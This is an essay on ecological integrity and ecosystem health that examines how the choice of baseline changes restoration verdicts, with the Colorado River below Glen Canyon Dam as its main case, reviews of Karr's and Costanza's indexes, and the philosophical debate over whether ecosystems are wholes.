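# Ecological Integrity as a Target: Definitions, Measures and the Choice of Baseline

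## What ecological integrity means and why it needs a baseline

Ecological integrity is the degree to which an ecosystem's composition, structure and function match those of a stated reference, or baseline. An ecosystem is a community of living things together with the soil, water, air and energy it depends on. Composition is what the ecosystem contains, above all its species. Structure is how those parts are arranged, and function is the processes that occur there, such as flooding, predation and nutrient cycling. Biological integrity is the living part of ecological integrity, and the phrase has been in US water law since 1972. The baseline is the state or trajectory against which people judge the ecosystem's present condition. A person or agency has to choose it, and different choices can lead to opposite management actions.

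### One river, several restorations

The Colorado River runs 425 km from Glen Canyon Dam, in northern Arizona, through the Grand Canyon to the Lake Mead reservoir. In *Science and Values in River Restoration in the Grand Canyon*, Schmidt, Webb and colleagues (1998) quantified how the river changed after engineers finished the dam in 1963. The flood expected about every second year peaked at 2,150 cubic metres a second before the dam and 679 after it. The water used to range from near freezing in winter to almost 30 °C in summer, but the dam released water from deep in the Lake Powell reservoir, which kept the river at 8 to 10 °C all year. Almost no sediment came through. Bare sandbars shrank, and marshes grew where there had been none. Three of the eight native fish species had vanished from the canyon by the 1970s. But anglers gained a prized fishery for introduced rainbow trout, and two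 endangered land animals, the southwestern willow flycatcher (a bird) and the Kanab ambersnail, moved into the new vegetation.

Suppose the instruction is to restore this river. Schmidt and colleagues listed five possible goals. One is to run the dam for power and water and let ecology come second. The other four all have some claim to the word "restore", and the predicted results differ:

| Goal | What managers would do | Expected to gain or hold steady | Expected to lose |
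|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized river | Keep the present mix of native and introduced species, with small changes to dam releases | Marshes, biodiversity, fishing | Sandbars, rapids, power revenue |
| Simulated natural river | Use the existing dam to imitate pre-dam floods | Sandbars, rapids, native fish and plants | Fishing, power revenue |
| Substantially restored river | Rebuild the dam's intakes and carry trapped sediment past it | Sandbars, rapids, native fish and plants | Marshes, migratory species, fishing, power revenue |
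| Fully restored river | Remove dams and non-native species | Sandbars, rapids, native fish and plants, aquatic habitat | Marshes, biodiversity, fishing, power revenue |

No compromise can achieve all of this at once. Riverside plants grow on what used to be bare sandbar, so more vegetation means less open sand. Floods that rebuild nursery habitat for the humpback chub, a threatened native fish, also damage the snail's habitat. A full return to pre-dam conditions would probably leave the canyon with less biodiversity than it has now. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the choice of a goal rests on values, not science. That seems right, though their own evidence shows that science can rule out some options. Even if every dam were removed, the river could not return to its nineteenth-century state, because saltcedar (a non-native shrub), non-native fish and their parasites have spread across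 the region.

Picking a date does not settle the matter either, as later changes in the river's temperature showed. In 1998 the problem was cold water. Native fish need about 16 °C to spawn, so Schmidt and colleagues expected warmer releases to help them, but warned that non-native fish would benefit too. Drought and overuse then lowered Lake Powell, and in 2022 the dam began releasing water from the reservoir's warm upper layer. *Declining reservoir elevations following a two-decade drought increase water temperatures* (2025) reports that this change let more fish pass through the dam and made the river below warm enough for non-native species to establish themselves. Smallmouth bass bred there for the first time. U.S. Geological Survey scientists associate these bass with steep declines of chub elsewhere in the basin.

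So in 2024 and 2025 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, mixed in cold water from the depths. This pushed the river away from its pre-dam summer temperature to save a fish that lived there before the dam. A meeting summary from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) records evidence that fewer young bass joined the population. The cold water also helped the non-native trout. The dam has no turbines at that depth, so the releases generate no electricity, and replacing the lost power cost $19 million in the first year and $6.5 million in the second (Fortune, 2026). The Bureau declined to repeat the releases in 2026, citing hydropower, according to the Associated Press' *Feds say no Lake Powell cool water releases this year* (2026). In December a campaign group sued. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Failure to Protect Grand Canyon's Imperiled Fish* (2026) faults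 the government, among other things, for not studying whether to decommission, modify or bypass the dam.

### Two definitions

The most influential definition of biological integrity in water management comes from *Ecological perspective on water quality goals* (Karr and Dudley, 1981), which adopted it from the biologist David Frey. It defines biological integrity as the capability of supporting "a balanced, integrated, adaptive community of organisms" whose mix of species, variety and functional organization are "comparable to that of natural habitat of the region". The comparison with natural habitat is largely what makes the definition measurable, because a surveyor can compare the fish in two streams but has little to count for "balanced" or "integrated". The same year, Karr turned this comparison into a score, the index of biotic integrity. *Igniting the transition from water quality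 to biological condition and ecological health* (Angermeier, Karr and colleagues, 2026) identifies the paper that introduced the index as the most cited in its journal's history.

Carter, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Ecological Integrity of Terrestrial Systems to Inform Management*, sought an approach that would work on the dry public lands of the western United States. They define ecological integrity as the extent to which composition, structure and function "fall within their natural range of variation", meaning the values a measurement would be likely to take without human disturbance. A range is better than a single reference value because fires and floods come and go, and an ecosystem should not score lower for fluctuating as it always has. But places without human disturbance are now rare. In practice, Carter and colleagues write, people instead use the probable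 spread of conditions during some historical period as the baseline, in North America usually the time before EuroAmerican settlement.

Some ecologists and philosophers doubt that ecosystems are organized tightly enough to have integrity in any literal sense. Both definitions can still be used if they are read as describing how closely an ecosystem resembles a baseline, because that comparison doesn't require the ecosystem to be tightly organized.

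### Health, biodiversity and naturalness

Managers often use "health" for the same purpose, but Karr (1996) wrote in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same* that integrity implies correspondence with an original condition, while health implies flourishing. He reserved health as the goal for land that people farm, log or build on, where integrity in the evolutionary sense is out of reach. Such land is healthy if its use degrades neither the site for future use nor places beyond it. A wheat field could in principle pass both tests with almost none of its original prairie left, though Karr thought that most modern farming and urban land use fails them. The first test also needs a baseline, because saying that soil has degraded means comparing it with the soil at some earlier time, which may be as recent as the last decade.

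Biodiversity is the number of different elements, such as genes, species and communities, regardless of where they come from. Angermeier and Karr (1994), in *Biological Integrity versus Biological Diversity as Policy Directives*, argue that this makes it a poor goal, because a manager can raise local diversity by adding exotic species and lower integrity in doing so. In one of their cases, people had reduced the flow of fresh water into the estuary of the Apalachicola River in the southeastern United States. The estuary grew saltier and gained fish species, but its productivity and its value as a nursery declined. Managing for integrity there would mean restoring the fresh water and accepting fewer species. Angermeier and Karr would also exclude introduced species from the count of biodiversity. That removes part of the conflict between biodiversity and integrity, but only by building a native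 baseline into the definition of biodiversity.

Naturalness can mean freedom from human influence or likeness to a past state, and on the Colorado the two conflict. Leaving the bass alone would mean less interference with the river but probably fewer chub. Carrying sediment past a dam would bring back the old sandbars but require more machinery. Angermeier and Karr's account of integrity uses both senses. It takes naturally evolved conditions as the benchmark, and it holds that human-caused variation affects integrity but natural variation does not. A pond that loses its frogs in a drought keeps its integrity, provided frogs can recolonize it. If the frogs disappear because a road has cut the pond off, integrity has fallen. A survey would record the same species in either case, so surveys alone cannot capture this part of the concept.

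Researchers also disagree about whether a state can serve as the benchmark simply because people want it. Henry Regier thought it could, but Angermeier and Karr reply that such states may be desirable but give no objective basis for assessing integrity. Carter and colleagues keep the natural range as the benchmark and add "societally desired conditions" as a second comparison. They give the example of flood control, where society wants fewer floods on large rivers than the natural range contains. Keeping the two comparisons separate seems better because managers can then see how much integrity they would give up for a desired condition.

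### Five references for one stream

Even people who agree on a natural benchmark may mean different things by it. In *Setting expectations for the ecological condition of streams*, John Stoddard and colleagues (2006) found that ecologists used "reference condition" for several distinct states. They proposed giving these states separate names and reserving "reference condition" itself for the undisturbed state.

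The choice of baseline affects the verdict on a site. In a hypothetical farmland stream, samplers find 12 species of mayfly, stonefly and caddisfly, insects that tend to disappear from polluted water. The stream's score is the number of species found divided by the number expected under the baseline.

| Reference | What it describes | Species expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | The stream with no significant human disturbance | 30 | 40% |
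| Minimally disturbed | Streams with very little disturbance, though not free of, say, airborne pollution | 27 | 44% |
| Historical | The stream at a chosen date, here 1850 | 24 | 50% |
| Best attainable | The region's best streams after a period of the best feasible management | 20 | 60% |
| Least disturbed | The best streams the region has today | 15 | 80% |

An agency that requires 75% would pass this stream against the least disturbed reference and fail it against every other. The historical score depends on the date of the survey. If the oldest usable survey comes from 1930, after farmers had cleared the valley, and lists 10 species, the stream scores 120%. The least disturbed score depends on the condition of other streams. If the region's best streams decline from 15 species to 12, the farmland stream's score rises to 100% even though it has gained no insect species.

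In a heavily farmed region, ecologists cannot sample the undisturbed reference. They have to infer it from models, old records or distant streams, and there may be no untouched site nearby to check the estimate against. The least disturbed reference is easy to observe but already degraded. Best attainable condition depends on a judgement about what management can achieve. Stoddard and colleagues place it no higher than minimally disturbed and no lower than least disturbed.

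### What a specification has to fix

A goal of integrity becomes usable, for a park warden or for a computer program, once somebody has filled in six things. In symbols, the manager measures variables x₁ to xₙ, compares each xᵢ with its reference Rᵢ by a distance dᵢ, combines the distances with a rule f, and asks whether the total stays within a tolerance T:

f(d₁(x₁, R₁), …, dₙ(xₙ, Rₙ)) ≤ T

The sixth item is a rule for changing the Rs.

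1. The variables, and the area and scale at which to measure them. Angermeier and Karr cite a review of aquatic ecosystems under stress which found many cases where species changed while the rates of processes held steady, but no process change without a change in species. A target that covers function alone can therefore overlook the loss of much of the composition.

2. The reference: which of the five conditions, at what date, on what evidence. "Pre-dam" is too vague for the Colorado. All 11 of the principal non-native fish were already in the canyon when engineers completed the dam, so a baseline of 1962 includes carp and one of 1880 does not.

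3. The measure of distance. Water at 9 °C lies inside the Colorado's old annual range of roughly 0 to 29 °C, so a crude test of range finds no departure on any day of the year, although the seasons have gone from the river. A comparison month by month finds a large one.

4. The rule for combining variables. Angermeier and Karr note that there is no accepted way to add up counts of genes, species and ecosystems, and suspect that nobody should look for one. An average lets a gain in chub pay for a loss of snails; a rule that takes the worst variable does not. Averages also hide location. In Nevada's shrublands Carter and colleagues found invasive plants and surface development highest in the northwest and southeast, but the shrublands' area, composition, patch size and connectivity furthest from reference in the centre and north.

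5. The tolerated departure. Wyoming caps surface disturbance at 5% in priority habitat for the greater sage-grouse, a ground-dwelling bird. On the Colorado, the Bureau's experimental flood of 1996 reached 1,272 cubic metres a second, which is 59% of the old two-year flood and nearly double the new one. It shifted a good deal of the debris that had narrowed the rapids, without undoing the narrowing. Whether that counts as close enough depends on a threshold that somebody has to set and defend.

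6. The rule for revising the reference: who may change it, when, and on what grounds. A least disturbed reference without such a rule sinks along with the region. A fixed one can go wrong as well. Managers bound since 1998 to bring the Colorado back to its pre-dam summer temperature would have spent 2024 warming the water for the bass.

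## Whether an ecosystem can be healthy

Ecosystem health is a judgement, modelled on medicine, that an ecosystem works well. The idea appeals partly because it seems to need no baseline. A doctor can diagnose pneumonia without knowing the state of the patient's lungs ten years ago. If ecologists could diagnose a lake in the same way, they would not have to agree on which past state to restore. In *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, the ecological economist Robert Costanza (2012) calls a return to some prior state an arbitrary and unrealistic goal, because people have been part of ecosystems for so long, and proposes health as the replacement.

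### Signs of distress

David Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, describes three ways to examine an ecosystem. The first is to look for signs of distress. On land these include fewer species, nutrients leaching away, falling plant growth, a shift towards exotic species, more disease and smaller dominant organisms. Lakes and coastal waters show most of the same signs, except that nutrients and growth increase because the water receives nutrients lost from the land. The second is to watch how quickly and completely an ecosystem recovers from an ordinary disturbance, such as drought in a grassland. The third is to look at known threats, for example by relating acid rain to the loss of fish species in Canadian lakes.

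The first two rely on comparison. A peat bog has few species, slow growth and small plants, but nobody thinks it is sick for that reason. These traits are signs of sickness only if they reflect a change, so an ecologist has to know what the bog was like before, or what other bogs are like. Rapport accepts the need for comparison in judging recovery, which he says ecologists must calibrate to each type of ecosystem and disturbance.

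### The index

Costanza defines a healthy ecosystem as one that stays active, keeps its organization over time and withstands stress. He proposed a single score for this:

H = V × O × R

V is vigor, the amount of activity in the system, such as the carbon its plants take up in a year. O is organization and R is resilience, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, explain how to measure these things. Vigor is the easiest. For organization they use average mutual information (AMI), which is high when food moves along a few specialized routes. If Tᵢⱼ is the material passing from species i to species j, Lᵢ is everything leaving i, Eⱼ is everything entering j, and T is the total of all flows, then

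AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ / T) log (Tᵢⱼ T / (Lᵢ Eⱼ))

Suppose two predators eat a total of 10 units from two prey species. If each predator eats 5 units of a different prey, the average mutual information (AMI) is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. If each predator eats 2.5 units of each prey, AMI is 0, although the species and the total eaten are the same.

Resilience is the greatest stress from which a system can recover, divided by the time it takes to recover. It tends to decrease as organization increases. If a prey species disappears, a predator that specializes in it starves, but a generalist doesn't. Costanza and Mageau therefore hold that a healthy system balances resilience and organization, and that the right balance differs between types of ecosystem. Estuaries, where conditions fluctuate a lot, should be more resilient and less organized than the open ocean.

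Researchers tried a measure of ecosystem health on six estuaries. The two with the largest total flows were the heavily polluted Swartkops and the fairly pristine Kromme, and the Kromme came out healthier. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from very few sites and the researchers already knew which was polluted.

The multiplication causes more trouble. In these invented cases, V is in grams of carbon per square metre per year.

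| Ecosystem | V | O | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forest | 600 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Weed-choked pond | 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Clear lake | 200 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 112 |
| The same lake after fertilizer runoff | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 125 |

The forest and the pond get the same score, though they have almost nothing in common. The lake's score rises after the runoff, although its organization and resilience have both fallen sharply. Costanza anticipates this problem, writing that over-enrichment with nutrients is unhealthy because it "usually" raises activity by less than it lowers the other two. But this is a claim about how lakes behave, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. In this lake O × R drops to 45% of its old value, so the score rises whenever vigor grows by a factor of more than 2.24. A manager told to maximize H would therefore have a reason to fertilize lakes that respond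 strongly. On Rapport's list, the same extra growth is a symptom of poor health.

One fix is to score vigor by how far it is from the expected level. The Cary Institute's *What Makes a Healthy Ecosystem* does this for land, comparing plant growth with what the same climate and soil would support without people. An enriched lake would then score lower for having too much growth. But this is ecological integrity under another name, and it again requires a baseline.

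The original index also needs a reference, because somebody has to decide which ecosystem scores 1 for organization. Suppose the pond's 0.25 came from a comparison with the best forests, and the best ponds reach only 0.5 on that scale. Compared with the best ponds instead, the pond would score 0.5 for organization and 480 overall, twice the forest's score.

Costanza and Mageau also argue, independently of the score, that human-caused enrichment is unhealthy because it ends the life of a nutrient-poor lake "too soon". That means sooner than the lake would have changed without people, so their argument uses a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without a given action.

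### Suter's critique

Glenn Suter attacked the whole concept of ecosystem health in *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes* (1993). Soderlund reports in *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor* (2013) that members of a review panel still disagreed about it nearly twenty years later.

Suter argues that ecosystems are not organisms and so do not have the properties of organisms, such as health. He also says the indexes have "nonsense units". If resilience is measured in kilograms of phosphorus per year and organization in bits, multiplying them by grams of carbon gives a quantity that describes nothing. Costanza's 0-to-1 scales remove the extra units, but the forest's 240 grams are still not an amount of carbon that anyone could weigh.

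Suter also argues that a number such as H is of little use to regulators because nobody can predict it. A toxicologist can test how much copper kills trout and use the result to advise on a discharge permit, but there is no comparable test for what copper does to H.

An index also can't show what caused a change in health. If the clear lake's score falls from 112 to 90, vigor may have dropped from 200 to 160, organization from 0.8 to 0.64, or resilience from 0.7 to 0.56, and each would call for a different investigation. Two changes can also cancel out, so that a steady score hides a decline. Publishing the three components separately would solve this, but then it's hard to see why they should be multiplied.

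Defenders of ecosystem health have concentrated on the objection that ecosystems are not organisms. Rapport replies that a metaphor need not be literally true to be useful. He concedes that ecosystems are "feebly" controlled compared with bodies, but argues that they have some capacity to recover from stress and can lose it, which is enough for diagnosis to make sense. Costanza likewise gives up the idea that ecosystems hold themselves steady as bodies do. Rapport, Böhm and colleagues (1999), in *Ecosystem Health*, add that if only individuals could be healthy, public health would make no sense.

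The comparison with public health is the weakest of these replies. A population's health consists of its members' health, but an ecosystem's cannot, because a parasite thrives by making its host ill. Rapport's point about metaphor is better, since people talk sensibly about healthy economies without thinking that an economy is an organism. But medicine has a fairly clear idea of what it means for an organism to work well, and a defender of ecosystem health who drops the comparison with organisms has to find a standard elsewhere.

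### Whose standard

In *Ecosystem Health*, published in the same journal issue as Rapport's paper, the philosopher Dale Jamieson (1995) argues that the standard of health comes from the people who call an ecosystem healthy or unhealthy. A friend who is ill can dislike her condition whether or not anyone else does, but an ecosystem can't dislike anything. Calling a clear-cut forest unhealthy therefore adds little, in his view, to the reasons people already have for disliking clear-cuts.

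An example from Rapport, Böhm and colleagues supports him, though they use it to show how ideas of health change over time. In nineteenth-century Cuba, plantation owners considered ten years of productive work from a slave acceptable, and their doctors kept slaves fit to work. The slaves had other ideas about health and treated everything else themselves. Unlike a swamp that is being drained, they could reject the standard others applied to them, because the bodies were their own.

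Robert Lackey (2017), in *Is Ecosystem Health a Useful Metaphor in Science*, makes the same point about policy. A malarial swamp and the rice paddy that replaces it could both count as healthy. Calling the pristine state healthy does not help, because "pristine" might mean North America in 1491, a thousand years ago, or before any people arrived. Lackey thinks society has to choose the goal, and scientists can then measure how far away it is. Elsewhere Lackey complains that scientists who use the term pass off a policy preference as science, since listeners conclude that any other state must be bad. Jamieson worries that the public will leave the problem to "ecodocs" when its source is how people live. Lackey and Jamieson both rely more on argument than on evidence of how officials or voters react to the word "health".

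Rapport agrees that values play a central part in both human medicine and ecology, but he denies that a state is healthy just because society declares it so. He argues that a forest that yields timber steadily while losing its wildlife and clean water is not healthy, because the criteria for health cannot contradict what the system needs to keep functioning. Within that limit, he lets society choose among a range of acceptable states. His position is closer to Lackey's than it first looks, since the limit would rule out a paddy that exhausts its soil but might allow a well-tended one.

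Another philosopher, James Lindemann Nelson, treated health as a "thick" concept, one that describes and evaluates at once (Norton 1995, *Objectivity, Intrinsicality and Sustainability*). Cruelty is a familiar example, since calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. If Nelson is right, nobody can separate the factual content of "healthy" from the values it expresses.

Nelson then claimed that a sick ecosystem creates moral obligations only if it has a good of its own, since nobody has duties to a "sick" carburettor. Norton accepts the thick concept but rejects this step. He says that repairing the carburettor becomes urgent if it is in an ambulance full of wounded children, and he thinks duties to future generations and to indigenous peoples can justify protecting ecosystems in the same way. That seems right, but the carburettor is then in good order if it does what the ambulance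 needs. Similarly, if the duty to protect an ecosystem comes from the people who depend on it, their needs also help determine what counts as good order.

### Why resilience is not enough

Resilience, the ability to recover, is hard to use as a test of health, even though it looks like the most objective part of it, because many ecosystems have alternative stable states. These are different conditions that each tend to perpetuate themselves under the same general circumstances. In the lower Great Lakes, which Rapport gives as an example, large bottom-dwelling fish dominated in some periods and small open-water fish in others. By 1995 the lakes held a mixture of introduced salmon, alewife and smelt that also appeared to be perpetuating itself. Rapport asks whether this mixture is a healthy community, but says only that the criteria for health must not depend on which stable state the lake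 is in.

If resilience is the criterion for health, a coral reef that has lost much of its coral could count as healthy. Suppose fishing removes the fish that graze on algae, and a storm then kills much of the coral. Algae cover the bare rock, so young corals have nowhere to settle. With less coral, grazing fish have less shelter, so the algae stay. The reef may remain in this state even after fishing stops.

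Suppose a coral reef can recover from losing 40% of its cover and takes ten years to do so, while the algae that could replace it can recover from losing 90% in one year. On Costanza and Mageau's measure, the coral reef has a resilience of 4 and the algae-covered reef has a resilience of 90, more than twenty times as high. The algae-covered reef may also be vigorous, so only organization would count against it. For anyone who wants the coral back, the resilience of the algae is the main obstacle. A manager therefore needs some criterion other than resilience to decide which state should be resilient.

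### Health as proper function

Philosophers of biology have tried to base the standard for ecosystem health on function. A heart that stops pumping has failed, and this seems true regardless of what anyone wants from it. If the parts of an ecosystem have functions in the same sense, the ecosystem is unhealthy when they fail to perform them. *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function* (2025) lists four theories of what such functions are: selected effects, persistence enhancing, systemic capacity and organizational. A parrotfish that scrapes algae off a reef is a useful test case for all four.

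On the selected-effects theory, a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. Parrotfish clean reefs by scraping them, but selection favoured scraping because it feeds the fish, so cleaning the reef is a side effect. Reefs do not reproduce, so selection has not shaped them as wholes. The essay *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?* by jdrakephd concludes that an ecosystem can malfunction only relative to a purpose that people give it. For example, a wetland that people have designated as a water filter malfunctions if it stops filtering.

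The philosopher Justin Garson has widened the selected effects theory of function so that selection includes some things lasting longer than others. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, find that this avoids some of the old objections but still does not suit ecology well. Their test cases include dormant species and populations sustained by immigration. Even if the wider theory worked, it would not favour coral over algae, because algae that outlast coral have been selected in the same sense.

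According to the persistence theory, a part's function is what it does to help the ecosystem persist. Fish that scrape away algae help a coral reef persist, but algae that smother young coral also help an algae-covered reef persist. Calling one of these a proper function and the other a malfunction requires a judgment about which reef ought to persist.

Odenbaugh (2019), in *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, defends the systemic-capacity theory, which defines a part's function as its contribution to some ability of the whole system. This suits research because ecologists can choose the ability they want to explain, such as coral growth or fish production, but it does not specify which ability a healthy reef must have. The 2025 paper on the four theories holds that a functional description is good enough if it improves understanding of the system. If so, a successful theory of function could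 explain much about reefs without showing which ones are healthy.

The organizational theory comes closest to supplying a standard. It focuses on closed loops in which the parts maintain the conditions for one another. For example, coral shelters fish, and the fish remove algae, which lets coral grow. Sfara and El-Hani (2023) call an ecosystem healthy when its own organization can keep its parts working appropriately and maintain the whole "under favourable conditions". They argue that some introduced species are harmful because these species do not fit into the loop and so threaten the ecosystem's ability to maintain itself.

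Some ecosystems would fail this factual test, but the algae-covered reef seems to have a loop of its own, and the introduced fish of the Great Lakes may have one too. Sfara and El-Hani could accept both as healthy, but then health would give no reason to restore what was there before. They could instead call the behaviour of the algae inappropriate, but then they would need a standard of appropriateness that the loop does not provide. The phrase "favourable conditions" raises the same problem, because cold water in the Colorado favours trout and warm water favours bass.

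Medicine avoids most of this trouble because it has an accepted reference class, the group against which a doctor judges what is normal. A heart rate of 130 is ordinary in a newborn but alarming in a resting adult. Rapport points out that medical norms are less settled than people assume, and Jamieson notes that German doctors treat low blood pressure that American doctors take as a sign of health. Still, doctors have billions of people to compare. Rapport thinks some regions have enough inland lakes to establish a normal range in a similar way, though few other ecosystems are so numerous. Even for lakes, researchers have to decide whether to include polluted ones in the sample.

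None of the four theories removes the need for that decision. The persistence and organizational theories rule out ecosystems that cannot sustain themselves, which is useful to know before spending money on one, but they give no basis for choosing between two that can sustain themselves.

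## Whether ecosystems have integrity at all

In everyday speech, something has integrity if it is whole, as a watch is when it has all its parts. Rohwer and Marris (2021), in *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable*, deny that ecosystems are wholes of this kind. They argue that ecosystems vary too much over time and from place to place, and that even the ties between species that evolved together are short-lived on a geological scale. In their view, ecosystems look whole only because human lives are brief and historical records don't go back far. They think that people who appeal to integrity usually care about something else, such as diversity, complexity or a cultural bond with a familiar state of the ecosystem. They want conservationists to name those values and stop using the term.

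Karr, Larson and Chu (2021), in *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable*, answered by citing four decades of biological monitoring, mostly in streams and rivers but also in tropical forests and on coral reefs. They added that integrity is already a goal in law and inspires the public. Marris and Rohwer (2022), in *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful*, replied that being useful does not make the concept real or morally valuable.

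The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether people can measure integrity, and the monitoring record is evidence mainly about that. Another is whether ecosystems are wholes in themselves, regardless of which baseline anyone chooses. Even if they are, people may have no reason to pursue integrity for its own sake.

### Organism or coincidence

Ecologists have argued for more than a century about whether communities of species form wholes. The American ecologist Frederic Clements treated a plant community as an organism, with structures and functions like those of a single plant. He held that after a disturbance a community passes through a predictable series of stages to a mature state, the climax. If he was right, communities have integrity in the literal sense of being whole, and an ecologist can work out what belongs in one much as an anatomist can with a body.

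Gleason (1926), in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, accepted that plant communities exist, since people can walk over them and measure them. But he thought that the vegetation of any spot depends only on which seeds happen to arrive and which of them can survive there. He describes newly dug ponds in farming country, all alike and far from other water plants. Wind carries cattail seeds into some, and birds bring different species to others. Within three or four years the ponds look different from one another. As they silt up, one may become a willow thicket and another a small meadow, again depending on what arrives.

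The lack of clear boundaries between communities is also a problem for the organism view. Along the Mississippi in southeastern Minnesota, each mile of floodplain forest looks like the next. Further downstream, species appear and drop out so gradually that nobody could mark where one community ends, yet after several hundred miles the flora is almost completely different. Gleason concluded that a plant community is "merely a coincidence".

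Ecologists largely ignored him until the 1950s, when most accepted his view. He denied only that the community has any organization beyond the effects individual plants have on each other. He knew that shade keeps prairie plants off the forest floor and that thick prairie sod keeps tree seedlings out, though some have since taken him to mean that species combine at random or do not affect one another.

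Fossil pollen later supported him. Botanists can date the layers of pollen preserved in lake mud and work out which trees grew nearby. After the last ice age, hemlock, beech and chestnut reached New England thousands of years apart, though they later shared the same forests. In the Midwest, spruce once grew with large numbers of ash and hornbeam, a mixture with no close counterpart today. Hettinger and Throop (1999), in *Refocusing Ecocentrism*, quote the palaeontologist David Jablonski, who concluded from fossils of the last 50,000 years that few if any modern land communities existed in their present form 10,000 years ago.

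The separate migration of species is strong evidence against Clements's view of a community as an organism, because an organism's parts do not move separately and assemble later. It matters much less for measurement, because a surveyor can compare a river's fish with those of 1850 even if the community is less than 10,000 years old.

Change alone also doesn't show that something isn't a whole. People change and die, but nobody doubts that they are wholes while they live. Holland and O'Neill, in *Integrity of nature over time*, distinguish integrity at one moment from integrity over time. They argue that conservation needs some principle of integrity over time, but admit that it is hard to state one. For example, when the ash and hornbeam dwindled in the spruce forests, it is unclear whether one forest changed or a new forest replaced it. With an animal there is usually an answer. Davis (2024),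 in a doctoral thesis, calls the rules for settling this an ecosystem's "identity conditions" and argues that choosing them requires value judgements. That seems a bigger problem for wholeness than change itself, because nothing about the forest determines which changes it can undergo and still be the same forest.

### Dependence comes in degrees

Ecosystems could be much less integrated than organisms and still be more than chance collections of species. The philosophers Hettinger and Throop explore this possibility using the wolves of Yellowstone National Park. The US government had exterminated the park's wolves by 1940 and brought wolves back in the 1990s. On one common account, elk multiplied without wolves and ate so much aspen and willow that beavers declined, which affected the streams. Many conservationists concluded that Yellowstone without wolves was incomplete.

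Hettinger and Throop doubt that this follows. If Yellowstone was never very stable, the hunters may have changed it much as a disease or an ice age would, leaving a park with different dynamics. But Hettinger and Throop also insist that ecosystems are not "mere jumbles of self-sufficient individuals". Both points can be right. If removing one species affects many others, that is a fact about the park, regardless of opinion. But the species in the park without wolves also depended on one another, so these effects cannot show that wolves were supposed to be there.

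The philosopher J. Baird Callicott replied to such doubts that human communities also change and consist of competing individuals, yet people have obligations to them. Hettinger and Throop answered that shared purposes hold human communities together, and that elk and aspen have none. This is a good objection to the claim about obligations, but it doesn't settle how much the species depend on one another.

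Agencies don't usually use "integrity" to mean interdependence, though. Hettinger and Throop imagine an engineered beach, where breakwaters and introduced species hold the sand in place. It might be more stable, more diverse and more tightly integrated than the eroding beach it replaced. It would then have more integrity in the sense of integration, but less in the sense of likeness to a natural baseline. Rohwer and Marris direct their argument from change mainly at integrity as wholeness, while the monitoring that Karr and colleagues defend measures likeness to a baseline.

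Karr's own earlier work made the confusion more likely. Angermeier and Karr defined biological integrity as a system's "wholeness", including "all appropriate elements and occurrence of all processes at appropriate rates". An ecologist needs a baseline to judge which elements and rates are "appropriate", although the word "wholeness" suggests that studying the ecosystem alone would be enough.

### What the fish of the Scioto can prove

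The best example in Karr and colleagues' reply is the Scioto River in Ohio. Between 1979 and 2017 it improved so much that as many as 70 fish species could again live in its main stem near Columbus, including some that had been absent for more than a century. Karr and colleagues credit monitoring based on integrity with helping to achieve such gains under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution. The recovery is good evidence that biologists can detect a return towards an earlier state, but weaker evidence that the concept of integrity was needed, since cleaner water helps fish regardless of how regulators describe their goal.

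Statisticians choose the basket of goods and the base year for a consumer price index, but they don't choose whether the index then rises or falls. It tracks real changes in price, though nobody thinks the bread, petrol and haircuts in the basket form a natural whole. A river's integrity score can likewise measure a real difference from a baseline, whether or not the river forms a natural whole. Marris and Rohwer are therefore right that successful monitoring does not prove wholeness, but "neither real" is too strong if it also covers the comparison with a baseline.

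One of Gleason's points does matter for measurement. Each pond acquired its plants independently, so there is "no more reason for regarding one as typical than another". An inspector who used the cattail pond as the reference would mark down the willow pond for no good reason. The inspector can avoid this by using the whole spread of ponds as the reference, as Carter and colleagues do with their natural range. The inspector then has to decide which ponds belong in the group, but can at least state that decision and test how much the score depends on it.

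### Integrity without the organism

In *A Defense of Integrity as a Conservation Concept*, Scoville (2016) tries to keep the concept of integrity without relying on Clements's theory. For Scoville, integrity is a matter of degree and depends on the kind and extent of human influence and on whether the appropriate species and processes are present. Processes such as nutrient cycling happen almost everywhere, so native species do most to distinguish one place from another. Scoville counts a species as native if it has been established for hundreds of years, rather than requiring thousands. A newly arrived species need not reduce integrity unless it harms its neighbours or disrupts the relationships among them, and a native species can reduce integrity in the same ways.

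The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that natural selection does not arrange species into communities, so to speak of their "integrity" is to revive the theological idea of a design in nature. Scoville agrees that ecosystems have no goal but denies that integrity requires one. He argues that chance has limits, since food webs almost always form a pyramid because less energy is available at each step up the food chain. He adds that a community that has lasted for centuries is steady enough to serve as a standard for judging newcomers. This is a reasonable defence of using such a community as a baseline, but it does not show that the community is a whole, since a food web of entirely introduced species would form a pyramid too.

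Scoville proposes the condition of landscapes before industrialization as the baseline, though he concedes that the date is somewhat arbitrary. He reasons that people before then had rarely destroyed species and processes as fast or as widely as industry later did. The loss of many of North America's large mammals 11,000 to 12,000 years ago is an awkward exception, since hunters were probably a major cause. Scoville replies that such extinctions were relatively rare and usually confined to one region, and that North America regained its integrity as ecosystems adjusted. This reply creates a difficulty for him, because if a continent can regain integrity without its mammoths, it could presumably also regain it after today's extinctions, given enough time.

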